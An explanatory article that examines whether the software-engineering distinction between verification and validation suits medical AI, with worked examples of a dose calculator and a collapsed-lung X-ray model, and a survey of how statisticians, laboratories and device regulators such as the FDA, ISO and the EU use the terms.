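# Whether the software-engineering distinction between verification and validation fits medical AI

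## The two questions and where they come from

Verification checks that a product meets its written specification. Validation checks that it meets its users' needs in its intended use, meaning the purpose, patients, users and setting its maker has in mind. Software engineers were regularly using both words by the end of the 1970s, and medicine adopted them along with the software. Device regulators now write both terms into law, though their wording differs, and several frameworks for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence (AI) start from the distinction.

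Most clinical AI works differently from the software those engineers knew. A program that looks for disease on an X-ray usually learns from thousands of X-rays that doctors have labelled, and no engineer wrote its rule for telling a sick lung from a healthy one. Such a program may also change after release, and the newest systems answer whatever question a doctor types. Hospitals and regulators still have to decide what evidence to accept, so it matters whether the two old questions are a good way to sort that evidence.

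### From a need to a tested product

Conventional software development starts with a need. Nurses on a ward, for example, want the right dose of a drug for each patient without calculating it by hand. An analyst turns the need into a requirement, a statement of what the system must do for its users (given a patient's weight and age, the calculator shall show the dose). Engineers turn the requirement into a specification precise enough to judge results against, which fixes the formula, the units, the rounding and the range of weights the calculator must refuse. Programmers write code to the specification. Testers then run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with what the specification requires.

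Testing depends heavily on the specification, because testers can only compare a result with something written down. Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American contractor TRW, listed the consequences of a poor requirements specification in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983). One was that testing becomes impossible "because there is nothing to test against". He recommended checking early whether each requirement was testable. "System shall provide real-time response to status queries" is not testable, but a limit of 2 seconds for one type of query and 10 seconds for another is. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, had quoted a 1961 paper by W. A. Hosier that warned against requirements such as "satisfactorily" processing all input, and he found the same fault in term papers his students had written about recent projects. On one of those projects, the team wrote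 its specification after finishing the program, and the result looked more like a user's manual.

Systems engineers often draw the chain as a letter V. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (Wu, 2024) describes the left arm as running down from the customer's needs, through the requirements for the whole system and its sub-systems, to the detailed design of components. The right arm goes back up as engineers build the components, join them into sub-systems and assemble the whole, testing as they go. In the usual reading, each test on the right corresponds to the design step at the same height on the left. Most of this testing is verification, in which engineers test a component against its detailed design, for example, or the assembled system against the system requirements. Validation comes at the top, where they test with users whether the product meets the customer's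 original need.

Wu's comparison of development methods rates the V-model high for verification and validation but low for speed and for coping with changing requirements. Boehm reported in 1979 that requirements changed by 25% during development on the average project at one IBM software laboratory. Wu also interviewed 11 practitioners from nine companies about products with machine-learning parts. They thought the V-model took extra effort, but that its clear boundaries between parts and clear assignment of who tests the whole system helped with problems they had met at work. None of this evidence comes from medicine, and it is more about how teams cooperate than whether the checks work.

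### Boehm's two questions

A program can pass every lower check in the V and still be useless, and by 1979 Boehm had collected examples. One order-processing project used structured programming well, but the team put too little effort into defining what the whole system should be, so the result was more error-prone and frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure before it. Another well-structured system could not keep up with its users' actual workload. Some medical information systems were so unacceptable to the doctors they served that their owners scrapped them without a chance to make adjustments. Boehm wrote that engineers who turn an arbitrary specification into a correct program "are not discharging our full responsibility".

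In a 1984 *IEEE Software* article, Barry Boehm reduced the difference between verification and validation to two questions. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives them as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The questions use the same six words in a different order, so they are easy to remember and probably easy to mix up. Software courses still teach them. Notes from BYU, for instance, list prototypes, usability tests and frequent builds that customers can try under the second question.

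The formal definitions are less tidy than the slogan. Course slides from UC Irvine reproduce a pair that they credit to the same 1984 article. A second pair comes from IEEE 1012, a standard from the engineers' association that publishes the magazine. The newsletter writer drchoma quotes its 2016 edition in *Verification, Validation, and Clinical Reality*. A third pair comes from ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary that manufacturers of every kind use. The International Electrotechnical Commission reprints the 2015 wording in its online dictionary, as Electropedia's *verification* (2024) and Electropedia's *validation* (2024). ISO's *Quality management* (2026), published in May, replaced that edition, adding terms and modifying definitions.

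| Definition | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm's article, in the UC Irvine slides | The products of one phase fulfil the requirements set in the phase before | The software, at the end of development, complies with the software requirements |
| IEEE 1012-2016, as drchoma quotes it | The products of a phase satisfy the conditions imposed at its start | The system satisfies specified requirements, including its intended use and user needs |
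| ISO 9000:2015, in Electropedia | Objective evidence confirms that the product fulfils specified requirements | Objective evidence confirms that the product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use |

The ISO wording puts "specified requirements" under verification, while the IEEE wording puts them under validation. A team that tests its finished program against the requirements document has therefore verified it under ISO 9000 and partly validated it under IEEE 1012. The UC Irvine slides formally define validation as compliance with software requirements and leave out users, so a program could satisfy the definition and still be the wrong product by the question on the next slide. Of the three, ISO's wording is closest to Boehm's pair of questions.

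The definitions also differ on timing. The one in the slides puts validation at the end of development, the IEEE's also allows it during development, and ISO's doesn't specify when it happens. Practice has moved towards validating early and often. In 1983, Boehm made "perform continuous validation" one of his seven principles, arguing that most errors enter before anyone writes code and cost more to fix the longer they stay. Under NASA's software handbook, engineers validate the requirements against the need before the main work of planning and building begins.

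Some uses of the joint phrase "verification and validation" don't cover whether a system meets the user's need. In *NIST Special Publication 500-234*, guidance on health-care software written in 1996 for the US standards institute NIST, Wallace, Ippolito and Cuthill matched every step of software development with a checking activity. They noted that these activities show only that the software requirements trace back to the system requirements, and don't test whether the system requirements are correct. A hospital could therefore receive complete records of these checks for a system that does the wrong thing.

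### A dose calculator that fails each way

Suppose the specification for the ward's dose calculator says 5 milligrams of a new drug per kilogram of body weight, a figure from trials in adults. The programmers implement this correctly, so the calculator shows 350 milligrams for a 70-kilogram adult and 100 for a 20-kilogram child, and it passes every test. But suppose also that young children clear the drug from the blood twice as fast as adults do, relative to body weight, and need 10 milligrams per kilogram. The child should have had 200 milligrams. The calculator is verified, but it is not valid for a ward that treats children. Further testing against the specification won't reveal the error, because the specification itself is wrong.

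Now suppose a pharmacist corrects the document to 10 milligrams per kilogram under the age of 12 and 5 from 12 upwards, but a programmer codes "under 12" as "12 or younger". A 12-year-old who weighs 40 kilograms should get 200 milligrams, and the calculator shows 400. This time the document is right, but the calculator doesn't follow it. A tester who tries the ages 11, 12 and 13 will find the error quickly, because the correct doses are easy to work out by hand. A study of the calculator on real wards might miss it for months if few patients were 12.

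Verification and validation each catch errors that the other tends to miss. Boehm's 1983 figures suggest how these errors divide in practice. In one tally of error types, computation errors came mostly from coding (20 types, against 8 from design), while user-interface errors came mostly from design (10 types, against 2 from coding). Verifying the code alone does not address errors in requirements and design, which he reported together outnumbered coding errors on large projects.

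Verification does not find every error, even in conventional software, which is easier to verify than a learned model, and even when the right answer is easy to compute. Boehm's 1979 survey describes a comparison by the software researcher William Howden, who tried several methods on a set of programs containing 28 errors. The best method, running the program along its different possible paths, found 18. Checking against the specification's requirements found 7.

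### A model learned from examples

A hypothetical model flags suspected collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Its maker intends it for adults in emergency departments, where a radiologist will read the flagged X-rays before the others.

To build it, the developers start with a neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns a score between 0 and 1. The numbers are random at first, so the scores are worthless. The developers then train the network on X-rays labelled "collapsed" or "not collapsed". For each batch, an algorithm measures how far the scores are from the labels and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes through this training data, the scores match the labels closely. The developers make several versions this way and use a separate set of X-rays, the tuning data, to choose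 between them and to set the threshold, the score above which the system raises a flag. (Machine-learning engineers commonly call this the validation set, one of several other meanings of the word.) Finally, they measure the chosen version on test data that played no part in the earlier steps, because a network with that many numbers can more or less memorise the X-rays it trained on.

Nobody can calculate the correct answer for an X-ray by hand, so the developers need a reference standard, the best available answer to score the model against. Here it is the joint verdict of three radiologists, who also see any later CT scan of the same patient.

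Four measures describe how well the flags and scores agree with that verdict. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a collapsed lung that the model flags. Specificity is the share of X-rays without one that it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so neither measure alone is very informative if the model's maker can move the threshold. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged X-rays that show a collapsed lung, which is what a radiologist looking at a flag wants to know. Calibration is how well the scores match the actual rates of collapsed lung. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 of every 100 X-rays that score 0.3 show one. A model can flag exactly the right patients and still be badly calibrated. If the maker of a well-calibrated model halved every score and the threshold, the flags would stay the same, but the scores would be half the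 actual rates.

The maker's specification contains one accuracy requirement: a sensitivity whose 95% lower bound is at least 0.85. The test data contain 200 X-rays with a collapsed lung, and the model flags 180 of them, a sensitivity of 0.90. The requirement is on the lower bound because 200 patients are only a sample, and another 200 would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 samples. One common method, the Wilson score interval, puts its lower end at

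$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p* is the observed sensitivity, *n* the number of X-rays with a collapsed lung, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.90 and *n* = 200 the result is 0.851, and the model passes. Had it found 179, the bound would have been 0.845 and the model would have failed. Finding 18 of 20 would also be a sensitivity of 0.90, but with a lower bound of only 0.70.

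Boehm's advice about testable requirements matters here because the margin is so thin. The older "exact" interval of Clopper and Pearson gives a lower bound of 0.8498 for the same 180 of 200, just below the 0.85 target. If a specification required a "95% lower bound" without naming a method, people could dispute whether the product met it. This specification names Wilson's method, so the model meets the written requirement on these test data, and its maker can call that requirement verified.

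Positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common the condition is. Suppose the test data also hold 200 X-rays without a collapsed lung and the model wrongly flags 20. Specificity is 0.90, and 180 of the 200 flags in the test are right, a positive predictive value of 90%. In an emergency department, though, perhaps 2 in every 100 chest X-rays show a collapsed lung. Out of 10,000 X-rays, 200 have one and the model flags 180 of them. It also flags a tenth of the other 9,800, which is 980. Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, about 16%. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged and the model still meets its specification, but the radiologist now gets about five false alarms for every true one. Whether finding collapsed lungs sooner justifies those false alarms depends on the department, how long its X-rays usually wait, and what the radiologist would otherwise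 be reading.

### When the names change places

*MoSpec* (Pompa, Panunzi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that turns equations describing disease into working computer code, reverses the standard definitions of verification and validation. It defines verification as assuring that a product "meets the needs or requirements of the users", and validation as evaluating whether it complies with "regulations, requirements, specifications, or imposed conditions". The swap looks like a writing error, because a few lines later the paper quotes Boehm with the names in their usual places. Pompa and colleagues also follow Boehm in practice, since they verify that the code reproduces the equations and validate the equations against experimental observations. The Project Management Institute's 2013 definition of *validation*, recorded in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, is assurance that a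 product meets the needs of the customer and other stakeholders, which is close to *MoSpec*'s definition of verification.

The slip also occurs outside medicine. Management Concepts, a training firm, swaps the two questions on a page for business analysts, giving "Are we building the right solution?" as the question for verification.

Swapping the two labels can do harm because people often read the label and not the evidence under it. Suppose a hospital's purchasing committee requires a "validation report" before it will switch on the collapsed-lung model. The maker sends its result on the 200 test X-rays, where the model found 180 collapsed lungs with a lower bound of 0.851, meeting the model's performance requirement. The committee would have what it asked for under the swapped definitions, but ISO 9000 calls this result verification. The committee still doesn't know whether patients in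 its own emergency department will be treated any sooner, or how its radiologists will cope with five false alarms for each real one. Conversely, a maker whose model did well in a trial on the wards might offer the trial as "verification" and never check that the software handles a rotated image or a missing file as specified.

This can happen without anyone misreading a definition. Under the IEEE wording, a maker could, with some justification, call the test on the same 180 X-rays validation, because it checks the finished system against a specified requirement.

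## What validation means in machine learning, clinical statistics and laboratories

Machine-learning engineers, medical statisticians and laboratory scientists each use "validation" in their own ways, and some of them use "verification" differently too. If a maker reports that "the collapsed-lung model was validated", this can describe a step in building the model, a test at another hospital, or proof that the model is fit for its purpose, depending on the writer's field. A hospital's purchasing committee could therefore misread the report even if nobody had swapped the definitions of verification and validation.

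### Choosing between versions

For a machine-learning engineer, the validation set is the data used to tune a model. The developers of the collapsed-lung model can validate it in this sense just by scoring each version on X-rays that the training algorithm did not use and keeping the best.

When developers pick the version of a model that scores best on the tuning data, that score usually overstates how good the model is. Suppose they compare 20 versions, each of which would find 85 of every 100 collapsed lungs in new patients, and the tuning data contain 100 collapsed lungs. By luck, some versions will find more than 85 of these and others fewer. If each version's luck is independent of the others', the best will find about 91 on average. The developers would see a sensitivity of 0.91 for that version, but it would still find only 85 of every 100 collapsed lungs in new patients. Real versions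 tend to miss the same difficult X-rays, which narrows the gap, but the developers need fresh data to measure it.

Medical papers use "validation" both for tuning a model and for the later test on fresh data. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation” in studies*, read 201 papers on diagnosis from medical images by deep learning, the training of large neural networks. "Validation" or "validate" meant tuning alone in 118 papers (59%), testing the finished model in 74 (37%), and both in 9. One paper used 400 cases for training, 45 for "validation" and 95 for an independent test. Another used a tuning set to pick the best model and a "validation" set to measure its performance.

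Of the 165 papers in medical journals, 97 used "validation" to mean tuning alone, as did 21 of the 36 papers in other journals. These shares are almost the same, so readers can't infer the meaning from the type of journal. Readers who mistake a tuning result for a test result will probably overestimate the model's performance, though Kim and colleagues did not check whether any readers were misled. They doubted that anyone could enforce a single usage and asked researchers to define the word early in each paper.

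The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, has asked applicants not to use "validation" for training or tuning. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, dated 7 January 2025, the agency noted that AI developers often use the word for tuning, while the device rules then in force used it for objective evidence that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use can be consistently fulfilled". The FDA groups training and tuning under "development" and reserves "test data" for data used in verification and validation.

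This is a draft recommendation that covers only applications to the agency, so journals need not follow it. It also leaves the other sense somewhat ambiguous. FDA uses "validation" both for showing that a device works safely and effectively in its users' hands and for establishing that it consistently meets its performance specifications. The maker could therefore submit its sensitivity result as validation, although under ISO 9000 it is verification.

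### Patients from the same hospitals, and from elsewhere

When statisticians validate a clinical prediction model, they measure how well it estimates a patient's risk of having or developing a condition. They divide validation into types according to where the patients come from. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) defines internal validation as estimating performance in the population that the development data came from. External validation measures performance in a different set of data.

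Internal validation is necessary because a model nearly always performs better on the data used to build it than on new data. Collins and colleagues showed this using the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They built models from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten variables unrelated to survival. They scored each model by its c statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815. When they built models on small samples and scored them on those same samples, the results ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were much too high on average.

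One remedy is the bootstrap. The statistician draws a sample of patients from the original data, replacing each one before drawing the next, so some appear twice and others not at all. They repeat every step of model building on this sample, then score the new model both on the sample and on the original data. The first score is usually higher, and the difference estimates the optimism. After repeating this *B* times, often several hundred, they subtract the average difference from the original model's apparent score:

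$$C_{\text{corrected}} = C_{\text{apparent}} - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(C_b^{\text{sample}} - C_b^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Training a large neural network several hundred times would cost too much, so developers usually hold back part of the data for testing. Collins and colleagues generally advise against splitting the data at random, because small or moderate datasets then leave too few patients for both building and testing the model. They accept that developers may split very large datasets for practical reasons. If the 400 test X-rays for the collapsed-lung model came from the same hospitals as the training data, a statistician would call the engineer's test internal validation.

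External validation can test a model on later patients at the same hospitals (temporal validation), on patients at other hospitals (geographical validation), or on a deliberately different group, such as children when the model was developed on adults. Internal-external cross-validation is a compromise between internal and external validation. Developers leave out one hospital, build the model on the rest, test it on the omitted hospital, and repeat this for each hospital. This shows how much accuracy varies between hospitals, and developers then build the final model on all the data.

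External validation in this sense is a type of study that a model can do badly in, whereas under ISO 9000 a product that fails has not been validated. Collins and colleagues warn that readers may take "validated" as approval for clinical use, and call it "unhelpful and arguably misleading" to apply the word to a model just because someone has done a validation study.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues go further in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). They argue that one external study is only a snapshot, because patients differ between hospitals, doctors and machines measure things differently, and all of this changes over time. They cite a model for deaths from Covid-19 that researchers tested in 24 groups of patients across 16 countries. Its average c statistic was 0.77, but the 95% range for a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. They agree that good results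 from dozens of hospitals would be reassuring, but these would not guarantee good results at the next one. Van Calster also co-wrote the article by Collins, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

### Who made the test

Medical laboratories use both "verification" and "validation", and the choice between them depends largely on who developed the test. In the United States the main rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which cover tests on blood, tissue and other samples from the body. A laboratory that buys an FDA-cleared test and uses it unchanged must verify the maker's claims before reporting any patient's result. It must show that it can match the maker's figures for accuracy, precision (how closely repeated measurements agree) and the range of results the test can report. It must also check that the maker's normal values suit its own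 patients.

A laboratory that modifies a test or develops its own must establish the test's performance figures itself, because it has no manufacturer's figures to confirm. It must also determine the smallest amount the test can detect and which substances interfere with it. The term for this in the CLIA rules is "establishing performance specifications", but laboratory staff usually call it validation. Under ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, laboratories verify methods that someone else has validated, and validate methods that they have designed, modified or used outside their intended scope.

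To verify a test maker's normal range, a laboratory commonly tests only 20 healthy people and accepts the range if no more than two fall outside it. Makers usually set the range to cover 95% of healthy people, and a range that does so will pass about 92% of the time. A range that excludes 15% of the laboratory's healthy patients will still pass about 40% of the time. Such a weak check makes sense only because the maker has already done a larger study.

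CLIA doesn't cover X-rays, but a hospital that buys the collapsed-lung model is in a similar position to the laboratory that buys a test. If the hospital runs the model on its own X-rays to see whether sensitivity comes close to the maker's 0.90, a laboratory scientist would call that verification. Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, called the same kind of check "local validation" in guidance last reviewed in 2023. A software engineer could defend either word, because the hospital is comparing the model with a written claim but on its own patients.

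### Verification as proof

Some computer scientists use "verification" to mean formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set. An attempt to prove that the ward's dose calculator follows the corrected specification for every age and weight would have failed at age 12, exposing the coding error. But a proof for the earlier version would have succeeded, because its code matched the faulty specification.

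For the collapsed-lung model, the property might be that changing the brightness of each pixel in a particular X-ray by up to 1% can't move the score across the threshold. Ordinary testing can't establish this, because there are too many combinations of small changes to try. But a model that gave every X-ray a score of zero would also have the property, so proving it would not show that a model can find a collapsed lung.

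### What the hospital may conclude

The table applies each meaning to the maker's sentence. The last row replaces "validated" with "verified", the usual word for proof.

| Who is speaking | What happened | What the hospital may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Developers scored several versions on tuning data and kept the best | This version beat the others on those X-rays |
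| Statistician, internal validation | Developers measured performance in patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data | Roughly how accurate the model is in patients like those |
| Statistician, external validation | Researchers ran the finished model on X-rays from another place or time | How accurate it was there and then, which may be poor |
| Laboratory scientist | A department measured the accuracy, precision and limits of a method it had built or changed | How the method performs in that department |
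| Quality manager using ISO 9000 | The maker gathered evidence that the model meets the requirements for its intended use | The model is fit to help radiologists read urgent X-rays of adults in emergency departments |
| Computer scientist ("verified") | Someone proved a stated property | The property holds for every input the proof covers |

The committee's next step depends on which of these the maker meant. If "validated" referred to tuning, the hospital still has no fair measure of the model's accuracy and should ask for test results. If it referred to external validation, the committee needs to know where the X-rays came from, how accurate the model was, and whether the patients resemble its own. If the maker meant the ISO 9000 sense, it should provide evidence from emergency radiologists using the model. Accuracy figures alone would not support that claim, however many hospitals they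 came from.

### A survey of people who build and use these models

Different meanings of "validation" may also affect how engineers and doctors work together. Chouvarda, Colantonio and colleagues surveyed members of five EU-funded projects for *Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* (2025). They received 49 replies, a response rate of about 70%, from 30 people in mainly technical roles and 19 in mainly clinical ones. The questionnaire covered the respondents' backgrounds, their overall strategy for building and validating models, technical validation, statistical measures, and bias and fairness. It ended with an open question about what else validation should cover.

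The two groups' answers differed significantly on 15 questions. Twenty-six of the 30 technical respondents said they used new datasets for external validation when possible. Of the 19 clinical respondents, 10 said the same and 7 said they never did external validation. With fewer than 200 patients, the technical group most often chose k-fold cross-validation, in which developers divide the data into several parts and hold back each part in turn, while the clinical group most often chose a single split. Sixteen of the 19 clinical respondents chose explainability as a reason to trust a model, compared with 20 of the 30 technical respondents. The technical group's top choice was being able to trace the data and the model, which 23 of them chose, compared with 11 clinical respondents.

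Only half of the technical respondents always checked new data before using them, and only 5 of the 30 always tested whether deliberately altered inputs could cause the model to make errors. About 80% of the clinical respondents said they didn't know how to analyse a model's errors.

The numbers are small, and most respondents worked on research prototypes. Some of the differences probably reflect training, since many clinicians said that a technical question was outside their expertise. Others may reflect different readings of the word "validation". The questionnaire came with a glossary, but Chouvarda and colleagues acknowledge that technical respondents may have taken the word to mean tuning, and clinical respondents to mean testing on realistic outside data before use. These different readings can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians who understood the word that way might be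 expected to report more external validation, and they reported less.

In answer to the open question, respondents from the two groups raised clinical usefulness, how easily a system fits into clinical work, and cost-effectiveness. These topics are closer to Boehm's question about building the right product than most of the questionnaire was.

### How often studies use outside data

Most published studies of medical AI do not report external validation, but the share that do varies widely between reviews. In an early count, *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2019), Kim, Jang and colleagues examined 516 studies of diagnosis from medical images, published between January and mid-August 2018, and found that 31 (6%) used external validation. Of those, 15 used data from several institutions, 5 enrolled patients by criteria set in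 advance instead of selecting sick and healthy patients separately, and 4 collected the data prospectively, but none did all three.

A review in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* covering a similar period found a much higher figure. Of 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, 169 (31%) used external validation. Sixty of these used public datasets, and the other 109 (20% of all the studies) tested at an outside institution. The review also included studies of tasks such as outlining organs, which Kim and colleagues had excluded.

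Alpers and Westphal (2026) made the most recent broad count in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*. They searched titles and abstracts by keyword for papers that developed or validated a clinical prediction model, with or without AI. They found 4,354 such papers from 2025, and 604 of them (13.9%) described external validation. This was the highest share since their count began in 2001, when it was 1 paper in 33. The lowest share was 1.3%, in 2007.

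A keyword search can count too many papers or too few. Alpers and Westphal read the full text of 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include external validation, and found that 17 only planned it as future work. If the same proportion held in 2025, the true number would be about 490, or 11%. But some papers will have done external validation without mentioning it in the abstract, which the search would miss. Only 50 of the 90 specified what kind of transfer they were testing, such as to other hospitals or to a later period.

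Counts for single diseases differ even more. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models* found external validation in only about 10% of 239 papers developing models to detect lung cancer. For kidney disease, *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports external validation in 21 of 169 studies (12%) and no identifiable independent data of any kind in 136. By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* reports external validation in 69 studies (76%) but external datasets in only 66, a mismatch the reviewers attribute to differences in definition.

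Some of the tests that reviewers count as external are not very demanding. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* counts 40 of 213 studies (19%) as externally tested. Most of the 40 trained on one public benchmark and tested on another, such as the 2020 and 2021 editions of the same collection, and few tested on patients at several independent hospitals. External evaluation was more common in studies of AI for antibiotic-resistant infections. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* found it in 45% of the studies it appraised, usually on data from another institution. But 8.8% of the studies misused the terms "external validation" or "independent". The reviewers thought journal referees could catch every case by asking which patients the evaluation data came from, and when and where the data were collected.

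A low share of externally validated models doesn't always mean the research is bad. Collins and colleagues think that setting data aside for external validation while developing a model is inefficient, and that researchers shouldn't do it just to satisfy journals. Van Calster and colleagues add that a journal's demand for external validation may tempt researchers to report only a hospital where the model did well. Both groups want later studies to test promising models in many places. Many published models will never be used on patients. A missing external test matters most for models that hospitals have bought, and none of these counts is limited to those models.

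## How medical device rules use the distinction

A company that sells the collapsed-lung model to hospitals is selling a medical device, and the law requires it to both verify and validate the model. Device rules on design use the two words roughly as ISO 9000 does.

The FDA's first quality rules, issued in 1978, covered good manufacturing practice but not design, so a factory could follow them and still make a badly designed device. In *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, an FDA training course for device makers, Tartal reports that adequate control of design might have prevented 44% of the voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Congress gave the FDA authority to regulate device design in 1990, and the agency's "design controls" took effect in June 1997.

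### Inputs, outputs and the two checks

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design controls* (2014) sets out the steps that US device makers had to follow until February 2026. Design inputs are the requirements for the device. They had to address its intended use, including "the needs of the user and patient", and makers needed a way to resolve any that were incomplete, ambiguous or conflicting. Design outputs are the results of the design work, such as drawings, code, manufacturing instructions and the device itself. Verification "shall confirm that the design output meets the design input requirements". Validation "shall ensure that devices conform to defined user needs and intended uses", and had to include testing production units in actual or simulated use.

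Tartal gives the example of an invented device that must be portable. The team decides that a first responder must be able to carry it and writes a design input of 3 pounds, plus or minus 1 kilogram. The mixed units make this input useless, so they change the tolerance to plus or minus 1 pound. The finished device weighs 3.2 pounds and meets the input. At a design review, the team realises that coastguards will use the device at sea and carry it with other equipment. They add an input requiring the device to fit into a standard Coast Guard emergency bag, and verify that it does. For validation, Coast Guard personnel carry production units in their bags. They report that the extra weight is negligible and that they need the device with them. Tartal sums up verification as "I made the device correctly" and validation as "I made the correct device", which restates Boehm's two questions.

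The device had met its weight requirement before anyone thought of the bag. A review meeting found the missing requirement, which weighing the device could not have revealed. This is partly why the old text required manufacturers to review and approve the inputs as well as test against them. For the collapsed-lung model, the main input is a sensitivity with a lower bound of at least 0.85, and the outputs include the trained network, its threshold and the surrounding code. Somebody has to approve 0.85 as appropriate for emergency departments before the developers test anything, so part of Boehm's question of whether the team is building the right product comes up at the start of the project.

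Device rules also use "validation" in a separate sense that applies to manufacturing processes. ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers, requires a company to validate any process whose output it cannot or does not verify afterwards. BSI's *Verification and validation* (2016), a set of slides from the British standards body, gives welding, packaging and aseptic filling as examples. Nobody can check that a sealed pack is sterile without opening it, so the maker shows in advance that the process reliably produces sterile packs. Similarly, the maker of a medical AI model can't confirm each flag the model puts on a new patient's X-ray before a radiologist acts on it.

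### The text that took over in February 2026

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) replaced most of the old text with a reference to ISO 13485, which regulators in many other countries already used. The change took effect on 2 February 2026. The section that held the design controls is now marked "Reserved" in the eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024). Makers of moderate-risk (class II) devices, high-risk (class III) devices, and low-risk devices automated with software must follow the design clause of ISO 13485 instead.

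The US rule now takes its definitions from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000. ISO has since replaced that edition, but the rule still cited it two months later, in July 2026, so a device maker who looks up "validation" in the newest edition is not reading the legal definition.

| | Old US text | ISO 13485:2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Design outputs meet design inputs | The same |
| Validation | Devices conform to "defined user needs and intended uses" | The product can meet "the requirements for the specified application or intended use" |
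| Planning | Procedures for each check, with results on record | Also written plans with methods, acceptance criteria and, as appropriate, a reason for the sample size |
| Design changes | "validation or where appropriate verification" | Verification, and validation "as appropriate" |

The FDA considers the two sets of requirements "substantially similar" when taken as a whole, and the practical difference is probably small for most makers, but two changes in wording affect the distinction. The sentence that defines validation no longer mentions user needs, although makers still have to include usability requirements in the design inputs. Makers who changed a design used to have to validate the change unless verification was appropriate, but now they must always verify it and decide whether to validate it too. A company that retrains the collapsed-lung model and meets the 0.85 target again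 has verified the change, but it must also decide whether to go back to the radiologists, and be able to defend that decision.

The *Quality Systems White Paper* from AAMI, the American association for medical instrumentation, counts the required written validation plans as a moderate amount of new work for companies moving from the old rule. A plan is supposed to prevent cases like one in BSI's slides, where a manufacturer that had moved its factory planned to test 57 items and to fail the process if any failed. It reported 4 failures and 196 passes, and concluded that the process was valid because 196 is more than 57.

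### What testing can't do alone

*General Principles of Software Validation*, the FDA's 2002 guidance, describes testing as necessary but in most cases not sufficient to show that software is fit for its intended use. Even a modest program has too many possible inputs and paths to test them all. The FDA therefore wanted makers to build confidence during development by reviewing the requirements, design and code as well as by testing. It also analyzed 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998. Software failures caused 242 of them, and in 192 of those the defect was introduced by a change made after the product first went on sale.

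Two international standards divide the software work. IEC 62304 covers the life cycle of medical device software, from planning and requirements to coding and testing. As quoted in BSI's slides, it requires the manufacturer's plan to list what will be verified at each stage, the verification tasks, their timing, and the acceptance criteria. The standard does not cover validation or final release, even for a device that consists entirely of software.

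IEC 82304-1 fills the gap for health software sold without its own hardware. The IEC (2016), which also publishes IEC 62304, describes the scope of IEC 82304-1 as the whole life of the product, including validation. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *Health software* (2016) lists separate sections for life cycle processes, which rely heavily on IEC 62304, and for product validation. BSI says, in almost the FDA's terms, that rules about process are needed because testing the finished product "is not, by itself, adequate" to address safety.

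The collapsed-lung model would run on a hospital's ordinary computers, so both standards are relevant. Under IEC 62304, the maker checks that the program reads image files correctly, handles a rotated image as specified and attaches each flag to the right patient. Under IEC 82304-1, it validates the finished product for emergency departments. The current edition of IEC 62304 was published in 2006 and amended in 2015, and it treats software as code that engineers write to a design. ISS's *IEC 62304 ED2*, the project page at the Serbian standards institute, lists a second edition that is only at the committee-draft stage. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the July 2026 working draft confines its AI guidance to an annex with no new mandatory requirements.

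### European duties

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021. It requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, accounting for the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. The technical file must summarise the results of all verification, validation and testing done before final release, both in-house and in a simulated or actual user environment. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which gathers and weighs the evidence that the device performs as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. Software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, so a notified body, an independent organisation that EU governments designate to assess devices, would examine the collapsed-lung model's file before sale. Some devices with certificates under the older EU directives can stay on the market until the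 end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a second set of duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. Makers of such systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, design for human oversight and make the systems appropriately accurate and robust. They must also test against metrics and thresholds that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose. This last requirement covers both of Boehm's questions, since meeting a sensitivity threshold is verification and showing that the threshold suits emergency departments is part of validation.

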